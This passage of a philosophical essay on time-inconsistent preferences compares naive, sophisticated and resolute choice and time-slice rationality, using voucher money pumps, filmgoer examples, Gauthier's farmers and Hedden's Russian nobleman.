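| From 5/8 up to 1 | 4 |

In the narrow middle range, the person wrongly expects that he would write the report in week 3 and would therefore put it off in week 2. Waiting in week 1 then seems to mean missing the film worth 8, which he counts as 4, so he writes the report in week 1 and misses the film worth 3. His mistake leads him to choose the best of the four dates, a week before the sophisticated person writes the report.

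For any given problem, a person whose β̂ is close enough to β behaves exactly like a sophisticated one. But however small the gap, there is some problem in which it causes a very large loss. Suppose β is 0.5 and β̂ is 0.51, and a task costs 100 today and 1.98 times as much each day. The person weighs 100 today against half of 198, or 99, tomorrow, so he waits. He expects to do the task tomorrow, because he thinks he will then compare 198 with 0.51 × 392, or about 200. But the next day he uses 0.5 again, so he waits again, and the same happens every day. After ten days the task costs about 92,600. A fully sophisticated person would have done it on the first or second day.

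A naive agent might instead reason its way to sophistication. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) studies agents that observe what their strategy would lead them to do and revise it, and shows that in O'Donoghue and Rabin's problems they reach the sophisticated strategy after finitely many rounds. In the four-film example, best replies reach it in two rounds. Once the naive filmgoer realises that he would go in week 3, he chooses to go in week 2 instead, when the film is worse. Once he takes account of that change, he goes in week 1, when the film is worse still.

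### Who saves more

Knowing that they will overspend later can lead people to save more now to make up for it, or to save less, depending on how much they dislike uneven spending. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, measure this dislike with a number θ, which is higher when the dislike is stronger. The utility of spending c in a period is c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), or the logarithm of c if θ is 1. They prove that the sophisticated agent, who foresees her overspending, saves a larger share of her wealth than the naive agent if θ is above 1 and a smaller share if it is below 1. Pollak had already shown in 1968 that the two save the same if θ is exactly 1.

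Their formulas give the following savings for an agent that has 100 units to spend over three periods, earns no interest, and halves the weight of all later periods.

| θ | Naive agent saves in the first period | Sophisticated agent saves in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 31.0 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 58.6 | 58.9 |

The sophisticated agent knows that in the second period she will spend too much of what she saved and leave too little for the third. This works like a poor return on savings. It gives her a reason to spend more now if she doesn't much mind uneven spending across the periods, but if she minds it a great deal, she saves more to protect the last period.

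The direction does not depend on the discount weights. The same rule holds for an agent who gives too much weight to the future, even though one might expect foresight to make her save less. The rule does depend on each self spending a share of its wealth that does not vary with how much it has. Groneck and colleagues find that the rule breaks down if income is risky or the agent cannot borrow freely, because an earlier self can then change the share that a later one spends by leaving it more or less money. A campaign to make people aware of their inconsistency would therefore not reliably raise saving.

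### Objections and replies

Sophisticated choice rules out only plans that would fail even if the agent adopted them. If deciding now to keep L would change what the agent does on day 10, a correct prediction would take that into account, and keeping L would count as an option. Critics can object that a sophisticated agent seems to treat its own later choice as if it were someone else's, predicting that it will swap the vouchers as it might predict the weather. Defenders can reply that the agent will make that decision itself, but not until day 10.

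This reply is convincing for Ulysses, who would abandon his decision once he heard the song. It is less convincing for the filmgoer, who faces no such influence. In week 1 he would be glad to wait twice and see the film worth 8. But in week 2 he would have to pass up a film worth 5 for the later one, which he then values at 4. Defenders of sophisticated and resolute choice disagree about whether a person can do that because he earlier decided to, and whether it would be rational.

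Critics also object that the agent pays for restraints it could do without, as in the second voucher pump. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a case in which a similar loss arises without a seller. A person must do a task in one of three periods. Doing it in period 1, 2 or 3 brings an immediate reward of 0, 5 or 1 and a later cost of 1, 8 or 0, respectively. Period 3 is clearly better than period 1, since it brings a reward at no cost. But if she halves later costs and rewards, she will act in period 2 if she hasn't already, because 5 − 4 = 1 is more than half of 1. In period 1 she foresees this and values acting in period 2 at half of 5 − 8, or −1.5. Acting immediately is worth −0.5, so she does that and incurs a cost for no reward.

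Her choice is reasonable if she has predicted period 2 correctly. Blaming her for missing the free reward in period 3 assumes that she could have relied on herself to wait. He and Zhou defend the equilibrium as the rational choice for an agent that foresees its inconsistency and has no useful way to bind itself. But this defence takes her later choice as given, so it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that choice is the mistake.

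Binmore's objection to backward induction, that someone who has just chosen irrationally may do so again, applies here too. The filmgoer goes in week 1 because of what he would choose in week 2, but he will face that second choice only if he makes the mistake of waiting. Sarver mentions the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or let the stakes grow, as a known case where this kind of reasoning gives implausible results. Lattimore and Hutter concede that it is not always clear that players should follow such an equilibrium.

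However, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's argument for their pump with the upfront payment also works for the films. Going to a film leaves no further choices, so the argument has to assume only that the filmgoer stays rational in weeks he could reach without a mistake. It is less useful when the recommended choice is to carry on, such as putting off the report in week 1.

A more serious doubt is whether people know their later preferences so exactly. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the films to a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. In any single round, each player does better by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Backward induction rules out cooperation in the last round, then in each earlier round. In 1982 David Kreps and colleagues showed that a little uncertainty can lead the players to cooperate for most of a long game.

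O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that uncertainty could slow the unravelling of self-control in a similar way, but they see two difficulties. Cooperation in the repeated game still tends to fail for a long stretch at the end, and a similar stretch of lapses could be harmful. Each self also chooses only once, so it can't build a reputation as a player in the repeated game can. A person could learn about his later choices only from his earlier patience, and only if he is unsure how strong his bias is. If he is unsure and has already passed up two films, he has some reason to expect to pass up the third.

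## The case for resolute choice

A resolute chooser passes up the third film because he decided in week 1 to wait for the last one, whereas a filmgoer who expects to pass it up because he has already passed up two is still predicting his own behaviour. McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that resolute choice can be fully rational, and he restated the argument in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993).

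### What separability costs

McClennen shows that sophisticated choice needs more than the premise that an agent should choose according to its preferences among outcomes. That premise does not settle what the voucher agent should do on day 10, because the agent preferred L (10 units on day 11) on day 0 and now prefers S (8 units on day 10). To conclude that it should swap, we also need separability, the condition that a choice at a point in a decision tree depends only on what can still happen from that point on. McClennen states this condition by comparing the agent with one that has the same preferences but comes to the day-10 choice fresh, with no earlier plans or offers. The fresh agent would take S, so separability requires the agent that planned to keep L to take S too.

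An agent can therefore care only about outcomes and still reject separability. McClennen rejects it because it leads to worse outcomes. An agent that accepts separability cannot coordinate with its later self. It can only predict what that self will do and adjust, as it would to a stranger. If it dislikes the prediction, it has to resort to ropes, stamps or supervision, which use up resources, reduce its freedom and often secure only part of what it wanted. McClennen argues that nobody can comfortably defend this way of choosing by its consequences when another way has better consequences.

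His model for a plan comes from the philosopher John Rawls's 1955 distinction between maxims and the rules of a practice. A maxim, such as "book early because fares rise", sums up experience, and a traveller can ignore it when fares are clearly about to fall. The rules of chess are rules of a practice, so a player can't take back a move by showing that this would make a better game, although the players could agree to change the rules before the next game. A resolute agent treats its plan like a rule of chess, so on day 10 it does not reconsider which voucher it would rather have.

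McClennen does not claim that everyone can do this. If the Sirens' song overpowers Ulysses's will, as an addictive drug might, the ropes are a reasonable precaution. McClennen's argument concerns a Ulysses who can still decide for himself but reconsiders his options when he hears the song and ranks them differently.

### Who gains on which day

Thoma (2017) explains in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* that, for McClennen, resolute choice has an advantage over sophisticated choice when its result is at least as good by the agent's preferences at every date, and better at some date. McClennen therefore does not ask the later self to give up something purely for the earlier self's benefit.

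The second voucher pump meets this condition. The agent holds L and knows that on day 10 a seller will offer it S in exchange for L and a fee of 0.5. On day 0 it can pay 0.4 to have that offer withdrawn.

| What the agent does | Value on day 0 | Value on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute: pays nothing and keeps L | 7 | 7 |
| Sophisticated: pays 0.4 and keeps L | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Naive: pays nothing, then swaps for 0.5 | 5.25 | 7.5 |

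The values for day 10 assume that the agent can save the 0.4 units if it doesn't spend them. The resolute agent is then better off than the sophisticated one by the standards of both dates. On day 10 it may wish it had S, but it would still rather have L and 0.4 units than L alone.

The comparison changes if the agent can simply take S on day 10. Resolve is then better by the standard of day 0 (7 to 5.6) but worse by the standard of day 10 (7 to 8). The same is true in the first voucher pump. A resolute agent that starts with S buys L for 0.5 and keeps it, which is worth 6.5 on both days. A sophisticated agent keeps S, which is worth 5.6 on day 0 and 8 on day 10.

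Mutual gain therefore justifies refusing to pay for restraints, but not holding out for the 10 units. An agent that holds out imposes its day-0 preferences on day 10, which requires another argument.

The philosopher Michael Bratman offers a possible reason for resolute choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a rational planner considers how she will see matters when her plan is complete, and normally avoids changes that she will regret. By day 12 both payments are in the past. If the agent then counts them at face value, it will be glad to have waited for 10 units and would have regretted settling for 8. However, the agent's discount function covers only present and future rewards, so it doesn't determine how the agent will rank past ones.

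Mutual gain also depends on offers that have expired. Suppose the seller in the second voucher pump never proposes to withdraw the swap. A sophisticated agent then ends up with S less the fee, worth 7.5 on day 10, so its day-10 self would lose by being resolute. The choice on day 10 is still between L and S less 0.5. Yet by McClennen's standard the agent has a reason to keep L only if the seller offered to withdraw the swap ten days earlier. A defender of separability will find this absurd, while a defender of resolve will answer that the agent's earlier refusal to pay made sense only as part of a plan to keep L.

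The filmgoer has more to gain than the voucher agent. A sophisticated chooser sees the first film, worth 3. The last film, worth 13, is worth 6.5 to him in each of the first three weeks, so in every week he would rather see it than have seen the first. In every week he would also rather see the film worth 8 than the first. He prefers the last film to the film worth 8 in weeks 1 and 2, but reverses that preference in week 3. Mutual gain therefore rules out the first film but doesn't settle which of the other two he should see. A resolute chooser who follows the plan he likes best at the outset sees the last film, but this lets his week-1 preference override his week-3 preference.

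### Promises to help with the harvest

Defenders of sophisticated choice hold that "take L and keep it" is not an option on day 0, just as a route over a closed bridge is not an option for a driver. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gives grounds for rejecting the comparison. An action is possible for a rational person if she would do it given sufficient reason, but the bridge stays closed however good the driver's reasons for crossing it. If the voucher agent would keep L given sufficient reason, then keeping L is possible, and the dispute is about whether the agent's plan provides such a reason.

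In Gauthier's main example, two farmers would each do better by harvesting both fields together than by working alone. The first farmer's crops ripen a week earlier, and he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. Once his neighbour has helped him, returning the help would take work and gain him nothing. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so each harvests alone.

The first farmer could get his neighbour's help by sincerely assuring him that he will help in return. If he is a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, an insincere assurance would probably fail. But he can't sincerely promise to do something he believes he will have no sufficient reason to do. Gauthier concludes that the farmer should judge whole courses of action instead of single steps. He would do best to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but he can't choose that course, because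 a sincere assurance includes the intention to keep it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and honour it.

As Thoma states Gauthier's test, an agent should honour an assurance unless it would have done better by giving none than it will do by honouring it. She notes that the test also works for resolutions. On day 10 of the second voucher pump, the agent compares 7 for keeping L with the 6.6 it would have had if it had made no resolution and paid the seller, so it should keep L. If it could simply have taken S, it compares 7 with 8 and is free to swap.

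In these cases Gauthier's test supports the same resolutions as McClennen's standard. Both also assume that an agent without a resolution would have been sophisticated. A naive agent in the second voucher pump would have swapped and had 7.5 on day 10, so the test would not require it to stick to a resolution to keep L.

Gauthier and McClennen apply the same reasoning to a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. Any payment will arrive before you are due to drink, so drinking will gain you nothing. If you know this, you may be unable to form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen hold that you should plan to drink the toxin and then drink it, because people who reason this way get the million. According to the Stanford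 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers find this conclusion completely counter-intuitive and count it against the theory.

Derek Parfit raised a more general objection. According to a review of *Practical Rationality and Preference* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that it is not always rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and he begs the robber to kill them. The robber has no reason to stay, because threats no longer work on the man. The man's ravings are not rational just because it was rational to take the drug.

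Gauthier would find it troubling if a person could act successfully on her best reasons and still expect her life to go worse than it could. But Parfit's example shows that the benefits of being resolute are not enough. Gauthier also has to show that these benefits give the farmer a reason to help when the time comes, after his own harvest is already in.

### The tempted agent's standards

The farmers' preferences stay the same throughout, while the voucher agent's change. Thoma argues that because of this difference, Gauthier's argument fails in cases of temptation, even if it succeeds for the farmers. In her example, she takes a coffee break and prefers watching one episode of a television series to watching none, and none to two. After the first episode, she prefers two to one, and one to none. A sophisticated chooser therefore watches none. Watching one episode corresponds to keeping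 L for free, watching none to paying the seller, and watching two to swapping.

Gauthier recommends deliberating in the way that best serves the agent's preferences. But after the first episode, the way that best serves the viewer's present preferences lets her watch the second. In 1997 Gauthier suggested that she should rely on her preferences about similar future choices, since even while tempted she wants to watch only one episode tomorrow. Thoma replies that the tempted viewer would prefer a policy with a single exception for today, and that instrumental rationality (doing well by one's own ends) does not forbid exceptions for particular days.

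Thoma gives McClennen a dilemma about cooperation between selves. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the plan. She is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that his neighbour has finished his harvest unasked. It might be nice of him to return the favour, but he gave no assurance that he would. If the selves are instead stages of one person, that person has changed her mind about the deal, like a neighbour who has come to dislike the farmer and no longer wants his help. It would be bizarre for the farmer to insist on helping. The analogy requires the later self to be close enough to the earlier one to own its resolution, yet distinct enough that its new preferences do not replace the old ones, and Thoma doubts that it can be both.

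The voucher agent's day-10 self gains 0.4 units from the plan, but that benefit alone doesn't create an agreement, just as the farmer doesn't enter into one by gaining from help he never asked for.

Thoma suspects that tempted people often misjudge what they want. If the viewer's underlying desires favour one episode throughout, she should stop after one for that reason, and an argument for resolve adds nothing. If her desires really change, the objections to Gauthier and McClennen still apply. Thoma allows one exception, where the viewer's desires leave open whether a second episode is worth the lost work, so that either ranking would represent them equally well. She would then have a reason to stick with one ranking, because switching could leave her watching nothing, which is worse than one episode on both rankings.

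### How an agent could be resolute

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. He tests them on the money pump where payment comes first, in which the academic pays the dean 20 dollars to keep contract A. A resolute academic would refuse all three of the dean's offers and keep A without paying. In one of the six accounts, the academic refuses because he values keeping to his plan as part of the outcome, which raises separate questions about how to describe outcomes.

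The academic might instead act against his preference, keeping A at the third offer because he planned to, even though he then prefers C. Gustafsson objects that the academic's preferences already include everything he cares about, so acting against them is irrational. Gauthier's reply is that keeping A is better than what the academic would have had without the plan, which is A less 20 dollars. Gustafsson answers that at the third offer the alternative is C, and the chance to pay 20 dollars has gone. This is the dispute over separability again. Gauthier's reply is somewhat stronger for the voucher agent, because in keeping L it acts on a preference it had on day 0, whereas the academic preferred C to A even when he made his plan.

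A planner could also revise his preferences. Once the academic adopts the plan, he comes to prefer A to C and has no temptation left to resist. Gustafsson replies that if the academic has to change his preferences to escape exploitation, this supports the claim that the original ones were irrational. He adds that adopting the plan and revising one's preferences is a further option that belongs in the decision tree, and that it may have drawbacks. If the effort of changing would be worse for the academic than losing 20 dollars, he would do better to pay the dean.

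Someone who wants to keep her plans rather than defend her old preferences can accept the first of these points. Bratman's later work moves in this direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now suggests that when rationality requires sticking to a plan, there may be rational pressure to change the preferences that conflict with it. If the voucher agent revised its day-10 preferences to match those of day 0, it would keep its original ranking and become time consistent, so it would no longer need resolve.

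On another account, adopting a plan removes the ability to deviate from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because people can usually still break their plans. Adopting a plan that did remove later options would also be an extra branch in the decision tree, like the ropes on Ulysses's ship, and could again have a drawback.

A better version of the idea leaves the person able to deviate from her plan. The philosopher Richard Holton treats a resolution as an intention that a person forms to withstand inclinations she expects to have. When those inclinations come, she does not reconsider the resolution. For Holton, people show weakness of will only when they break a resolution. *What in the world is weakness of will?* gives the example of a smoker who thinks she ought to quit but has never resolved to. She acts against her judgement, but she is not weak-willed in Holton's sense. Cohen and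 Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, likewise treat resolve as a separate rational capacity for maintaining intentions.

Resolve may take effort, however. A review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he cites empirical evidence that resisting temptation uses up willpower, much as physical effort uses up muscular energy. If refusing the swap on day 10 would take more than 0.4 units of effort, the voucher agent would do better to pay the seller to withdraw the offer.

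Gustafsson next considers a second-order preference, which is a preference about which preferences to act on. The academic still prefers C to A, but he keeps A because he also prefers to be steadfast. Gustafsson objects that a regard for earlier commitments should count among the academic's overall preferences, in which case a separate level is unnecessary. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) also raises the practical problem that temptation makes the reasons for giving in very salient, so a second-order intention or desire may be too weak to resist it.

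The best defence of the second level is psychological. A person can want a cigarette and also want not to act on that desire, and a description that adds the two together leaves out the conflict. Keeping them separate may explain how she resists, but it doesn't answer Gustafsson's objection, because he is asking what she should do once she has taken both desires into account.

The remaining account is more cautious: an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to do otherwise. This would not help the academic at the third offer or the voucher agent on day 10, since both prefer to deviate. It can help people who find two options impossible to rank. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better than the other, and they are not equally good. Abraham might reasonably set out and then,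 just as reasonably, turn back at the foot of the mountain. That would be worse than never having left, because he would have damaged his son's trust for nothing. He would avoid this result if he kept to his plan unless he preferred to abandon it.

Gustafsson denies that rationality requires this. In Abraham's case, the objection is that he had a reason not to plan to turn back, namely that staying at home was better, but this reason has lapsed by the foot of the mountain because he can no longer stay at home. Bratman would reply that agents are under a general rational pressure to keep to a plan if nothing is wrong with it. Rabinowicz, who proposed the approach in 1995, stressed the weaker point that an agent can reasonably expect to follow its plan in such cases. That expectation could guide earlier choices even if abandoning the plan would not be irrational.

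### Binding oneself and looking back

Resolve can mean a power to bind oneself or a readiness to give the past weight in a present choice, though readers of McClennen often treat it as a single ability. If the voucher agent binds itself on day 0, it can't swap on day 10. This is precommitment without an external device, and a sophisticated agent with this power would use it. It is compatible with separability because by day 10 the agent has no choice to make.

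An agent that takes the past into account can still swap on day 10, but it keeps L because it planned to. A newcomer with the same preferences and options would take S, so this agent violates separability.

We can separate the two by changing what the agent did or remembers. If it bound itself on day 0 and then forgot, it would keep L without regard for the past, but *McClennen on Resolute Choice* points out that acting on an earlier plan requires memory. If the agent never made a plan, it has not bound itself, but it can still ask what it would have resolved on day 0 and act on the answer. McClennen allows that such a hypothetical resolution can be relevant to the choice.

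Gustafsson's point that a new power belongs in the decision tree, and may have a downside, applies to binding but not to an agent that leaves all its options in place and chooses among them differently. The objection to that agent is that it lost its reason for keeping L when it stopped preferring L.

### A procedure for cooperating selves

Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, turns McClennen's idea of cooperation into decision procedures. His agents, like the ambiguity-averse woman with the two urns, dislike betting when they don't know the odds. Their selves agree on one goal, to avoid dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another available plan does at least as well whatever happens and better in some event.

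One of his examples uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody will toss a coin and then draw a ball. Suppose the agent treats black and yellow as if each had a chance of only 0.2 (this figure and the small payments below are illustrative). It can take a ticket now, which pays 1 unit for certain and another 100 if the result is heads and black or tails and yellow. Or it can wait for the coin toss. After heads, it can choose either a bet that pays 100 on red, or 2 units plus a bet that pays 100 on black. After tails, it has the same choice with yellow in place of black.

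The plan "black after heads, yellow after tails" beats the ticket by 1 unit whatever happens. The agent also likes this plan best before the toss, because the coin makes its chance of winning exactly one third however many balls are black. But after heads, it values the bet on black at 2 + 20 = 22 and the bet on red at 33.3, so it would choose red, as it would after tails. A sophisticated agent therefore values waiting at 33.3 and the ticket at 34.3, and takes the dominated ticket.

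In the least demanding of Jaffray's procedures, each self promises only to avoid steps that are not part of any undominated plan. The agent removes those steps from the tree and reasons backwards through what is left. This prevents money pumps and stops the agent from paying to avoid information. In the urn example, the procedure removes the ticket, so the agent waits and bets on red. No other plan beats this one in every event, but at the outset the agent values this plan 1 unit less than the ticket. Jaffray also shows that in a larger tree the procedure can still produce a dominated plan, because each step may belong to some undominated plan even if no single undominated plan contains them all.

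A stronger procedure prevents this. The agent assigns positive weights to the possible events, finds the plan with the highest weighted gain, and repeats this with other weights to build a list of undominated plans. Working backwards, each self then chooses by its own preferences, but only among continuations that fit together into a plan on the list. Some selves may have to give up a great deal, so Jaffray also describes a version that limits how much value any self must sacrifice. This version may find no plan that all the selves will accept.

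The size of the sacrifice is a useful measure of how much resolve a plan requires. The self that sees heads would have to give up about 11.3 to bet on black. In the second voucher pump, the day-10 self gives up 0.5 by refusing the seller, since it values the swap at 7.5 and L at 7. It would give up 1 by refusing a free swap. Jaffray grants that it is fair to ask why the selves should cooperate at all. He replies that they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. These conditions make cooperation easier, but they don't answer Thoma's objection that the later self never agreed to it.

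### When a resolution should give way

McClennen criticizes the agent that reconsiders its plan even though it has learned nothing relevant. A resolute agent can and should still respond to news. Suppose that on day 5 the voucher agent learns that L will pay only with probability p. By its day-0 preferences, L is then worth 7p and S is worth 5.6. If the agent had planned for this possibility, it would have resolved to keep L unless p fell below 0.8.

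On day 10, however, the agent wants to swap regardless of the value of p. If p is 0.95, it has real news about the issuer but also strongly wants S, so it may be tempted to treat the news as its reason for swapping. Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, studies how resolutions overcome such rationalisations.

Gauthier's two questions do not, on their own, work well when the agent receives news. Suppose that p falls to 0.5 in the second voucher pump. Keeping L is now worth 3.5 on day 10. Without a resolution, the agent would have paid 0.4 and held the same doubtful voucher, for a total of 3.1. It did better by making the resolution, so by the test it should keep L. Yet its day-0 self would have wanted it to swap, since S was worth 5.25 on day 0 even after the fee, and the doubtful L only 3.5. Gauthier does not insist on keeping L in such a case, and allows that people can reasonably change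 their minds when a situation differs from what they expected.

Some events are too unusual to plan for. When one happens, the agent has to work out on day 10 what it would have wanted on day 0, and by then it has a motive to get the answer wrong. It helps to disregard anything the agent already took into account when it made the plan. That includes its desire for S, since it knew on day 0 that it would want S on day 10.

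A good plan may also be less exact than a resolution. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consider someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. One more second will never make the difference, but if she goes on long enough she won't finish the memo. She has to stop in time to finish, but she doesn't have to choose the exact moment beforehand, or stick to it if she does. If she planned a ten-minute break and stops after eleven, she may have broken a resolution without being unreasonable.

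Changes in values are harder to judge. Gauthier says they can make a change of mind reasonable, but the voucher agent could also call its new preference for S a change in values. Thoma mentions an example from the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, in which a well-informed woman resolves to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Her request may reflect what she cares about better than her resolution did, even if her preference lasts only a few hours. Like the voucher agent, she made a plan and later came to prefer something else. Anyone who thinks that she should have the epidural but that the agent should keep L must therefore base the distinction on what she has learned about the pain or on how much each of them would give up by holding out.

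## The view that each moment's preferences stand alone

Anyone who thinks the voucher agent should keep L (10 units on day 11) has to explain why a preference from day 0 matters on day 10, when the agent no longer has it. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that it does not matter. In his view, the requirements of rationality apply only to an agent at a single moment, or "time-slice".

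Philosophers now call this position time-slice rationality. Hedden defended it at length in a 2015 book. Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, summarizes the book in two claims. The first is that rationality places no requirements on how an agent's attitudes at one time fit its attitudes at another. The second is that an agent should treat its beliefs about its own past and future attitudes just as it treats its beliefs about other people's.

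On this view, the voucher agent makes no mistake by preferring L on day 0 and then preferring S (8 units that day) on day 10. On day 0 it should plan around its later preference as it would around a colleague's, and on day 10 it should take S. It acts like a sophisticated agent but has no reason to see the reversal as a defect. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, likewise doubts that rationality requires dynamic consistency, because a person at different times is no more a single decision-maker than a group of people is.

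### A Russian and his older self

The idea has roots in Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) compares a person's survival to a nation's. A nation's people and institutions can change gradually, so historians sometimes divide its past into successive nations, such as Anglo-Saxon and Medieval England. Parfit suggests that we can also speak of successive selves when someone's character or convictions have changed enough.

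His example is a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs her, and to regard the man who begs as a later self. When his ideals fade and he asks for her consent, she may feel that she owes her promise to the young man she married, and that her middle-aged husband cannot release her from it.

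Parfit uses this example to discuss promises, not consistency, and it supports tolerance of changing values only up to a point. If the older man is in effect someone else, he does not contradict himself by wanting the land, but the young man is then giving away another person's property.

Parfit also sets aside cases in which something clouds a person's judgement, such as a smoker begging for cigarettes or Odysseus at the mast. We can explain why nobody should obey the person's requests in these cases without mentioning later selves. The voucher agent is also a poor example of a later self, since its memories and character need hardly change in ten days. Hedden's claim is broader than Parfit's because it covers any two moments, however alike the agent is at both.

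Hedden adapts the example of the Russian nobleman to show exploitation without an exploiter. At 20, the nobleman is a fervent leftist. By 60, when he will inherit $100,000, he will be an equally fervent rightist. He can sign a contract now that commits $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes, whether or not he signed. If he makes both donations, they cancel out. Hedden gives only the order of the nobleman's preferences, so the numbers below are illustrative.

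| What he does | Utility at 20 | Utility at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to the left only | 10 | 0 |
| Gives to neither | 6 | 6 |
| Gives to both | 4 | 4 |
| Gives to the right only | 0 | 10 |

At 20 he does better by signing, and at 60 by giving to the right, whatever he does at the other age. So he gives away his whole inheritance to no effect, although at both ages he would rather have kept it. Hedden points out that this is a prisoner's dilemma between his younger and older selves. When two prisoners betray each other and both do badly, we do not conclude that either had irrational preferences, and Hedden thinks we should not conclude it here.

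### Decisions and the present perspective

A critic might argue that the nobleman's preferences are irrational because they leave him with three demands he cannot jointly meet: he ought to sign at 20, ought to give to the right at 60, and ought not to do both. Hedden rejects the third demand, arguing that a person's options at any moment are the decisions he can make at that moment. At 20 the nobleman can decide to give only to the left, but his older self will determine whether he carries this out.

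Hedden's reason is that what someone ought to do depends on what she now believes and wants. A hiker who doubts that she can ford a swollen creek is not irrational to look for another crossing, even if she could have forded it. If the nobleman knows at 20 that he can bind his older self, he should do so, and it would be irrational to sign the contract and leave the later donation open. But if he wrongly believes he has bound himself, or believes he cannot, he may make both donations without having decided badly at either age.

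Doody (2019) gives a related argument in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*. If rationality means doing what makes most sense from one's present perspective, then what one actually wanted last week is irrelevant. Someone who has forgotten yesterday's plan cannot act on advice to follow it. She can act on advice to follow the plan she now believes she made, but that advice concerns only her present state.

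This argument leaves room for resolute choice, because a resolute agent acts on a plan it remembers, and that memory is part of its present state. To deny the plan any special authority, Hedden must also claim that an agent should treat its own earlier attitudes like those of other people. Someone who thinks that making a plan yourself gives you a reason to follow it will reject that claim.

### Cycles and foreseeable reversals

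Hedden's defence seems too broad, because every money pump takes time. The academic who starts with contract A and pays the dean 60 dollars to end up with it again also makes a series of decisions, each of which suits his preferences at that moment. If a loss spread over several decisions never counts against an agent's preferences, then the academic's loss doesn't count against his cyclic preferences.

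Hedden accepts that the pump proves nothing against the academic, but he sketches an argument against cycles that doesn't rely on trades. The argument is loosely based on work by the philosopher Niko Kolodny.

1. Reasons support a preference for A over B only if there is more reason to want A than to want B.
2. If there is more reason to want A than B, and more reason to want B than C, then there is more reason to want A than C.
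3. So reasons cannot support all three of the preferences in a cycle.

The academic has all three preferences at once, so the cycle is a fault in a single time-slice. The argument does not apply to the voucher agent, whose preferences on any one day contain no cycle.

Hedden expects the argument to be controversial, and Rabinowicz describes a case that challenges it. Three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a blue and a green ball. A buyer who cannot tell very similar shades apart can see only three differences between the boxes. Box 2 has a nicer blue than box 1, box 3 a nicer green than box 2, and box 1 a nicer red than box 3. He therefore prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2 and 1 to 3, and has a sensible reason for each preference. A defender of the second step must say that at least one of these reasons is weaker than it looks.

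We could also ask the buyer to choose one of the three boxes, with no trading. Whichever he takes, he prefers another. Rabinowicz replies that a preference between two boxes may reflect only what is worth choosing when those two are on offer. Each box might be an acceptable choice when all three are available. He calls such a cycle benign, and calls a cycle vicious if no option is worth choosing from the whole set.

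Even if we let the money pumps count, the academic also differs from the voucher agent because his later selves want exactly what he wants now. If all the members of a group rank a set of certain outcomes in the same order, from best to worst, and foresee one another's choices, they will reach the best outcome available, and a seller cannot make them pay for nothing. So when selves that agree still lose money, the cause must be the preferences they share or how they reason. The voucher agent's selves disagree, and that disagreement could also explain its loss.

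A critic can still object that the voucher agent is nothing like the Russian. The Russian loses his ideals over many years, whereas the agent applies the same rule throughout, so anyone who knows the rule can calculate the reversal on day 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction. Some people change so much that they have no lasting concerns, and inconsistency may then be inevitable. It is more puzzling when people have lasting concerns, such as a decent retirement, but make choices that serve those concerns badly.

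The agent's preferences on day 0 aren't enough to predict a reversal. Another agent could have the same preferences that day, keep its weights attached to calendar dates, and never reverse. We must also know that the agent will apply its rule afresh on day 10, which is Halevy's time invariance. So the fault isn't in the day 0 preferences alone.

The objection does defeat one defence of the voucher agent, that people may change their values without error, because the agent's values have not changed in the relevant sense. The agent has to claim instead that it is reasonable, every day, to care especially about that day. The view that rationality governs only single moments neither supports nor refutes this claim.

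According to Lenman, Hedden himself holds that there is only one rational set of ultimate preferences, meaning preferences between complete ways the world could go. If so, an agent that ranks the history with L above the history with S on day 0, and below it on day 10, must be wrong on one of those days, and the nobleman must be wrong at 20 or at 60. Perfectly rational selves would then agree across time even without a requirement to agree. Lenman finds Hedden's argument for this claim far too quick, and anyone drawn to time-slice rationality because it tolerates changes of values would have to reject the claim.

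Lenman also objects that getting things right at each moment is not enough to make someone rational. He imagines Professor Lucky, who forms every belief and makes every decision at random, and by a fluke is always right. Podgorski (2016) likewise argues that we can assess mental processes that take time, such as reasoning. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that any requirements on such processes would derive from more basic ones about single moments.

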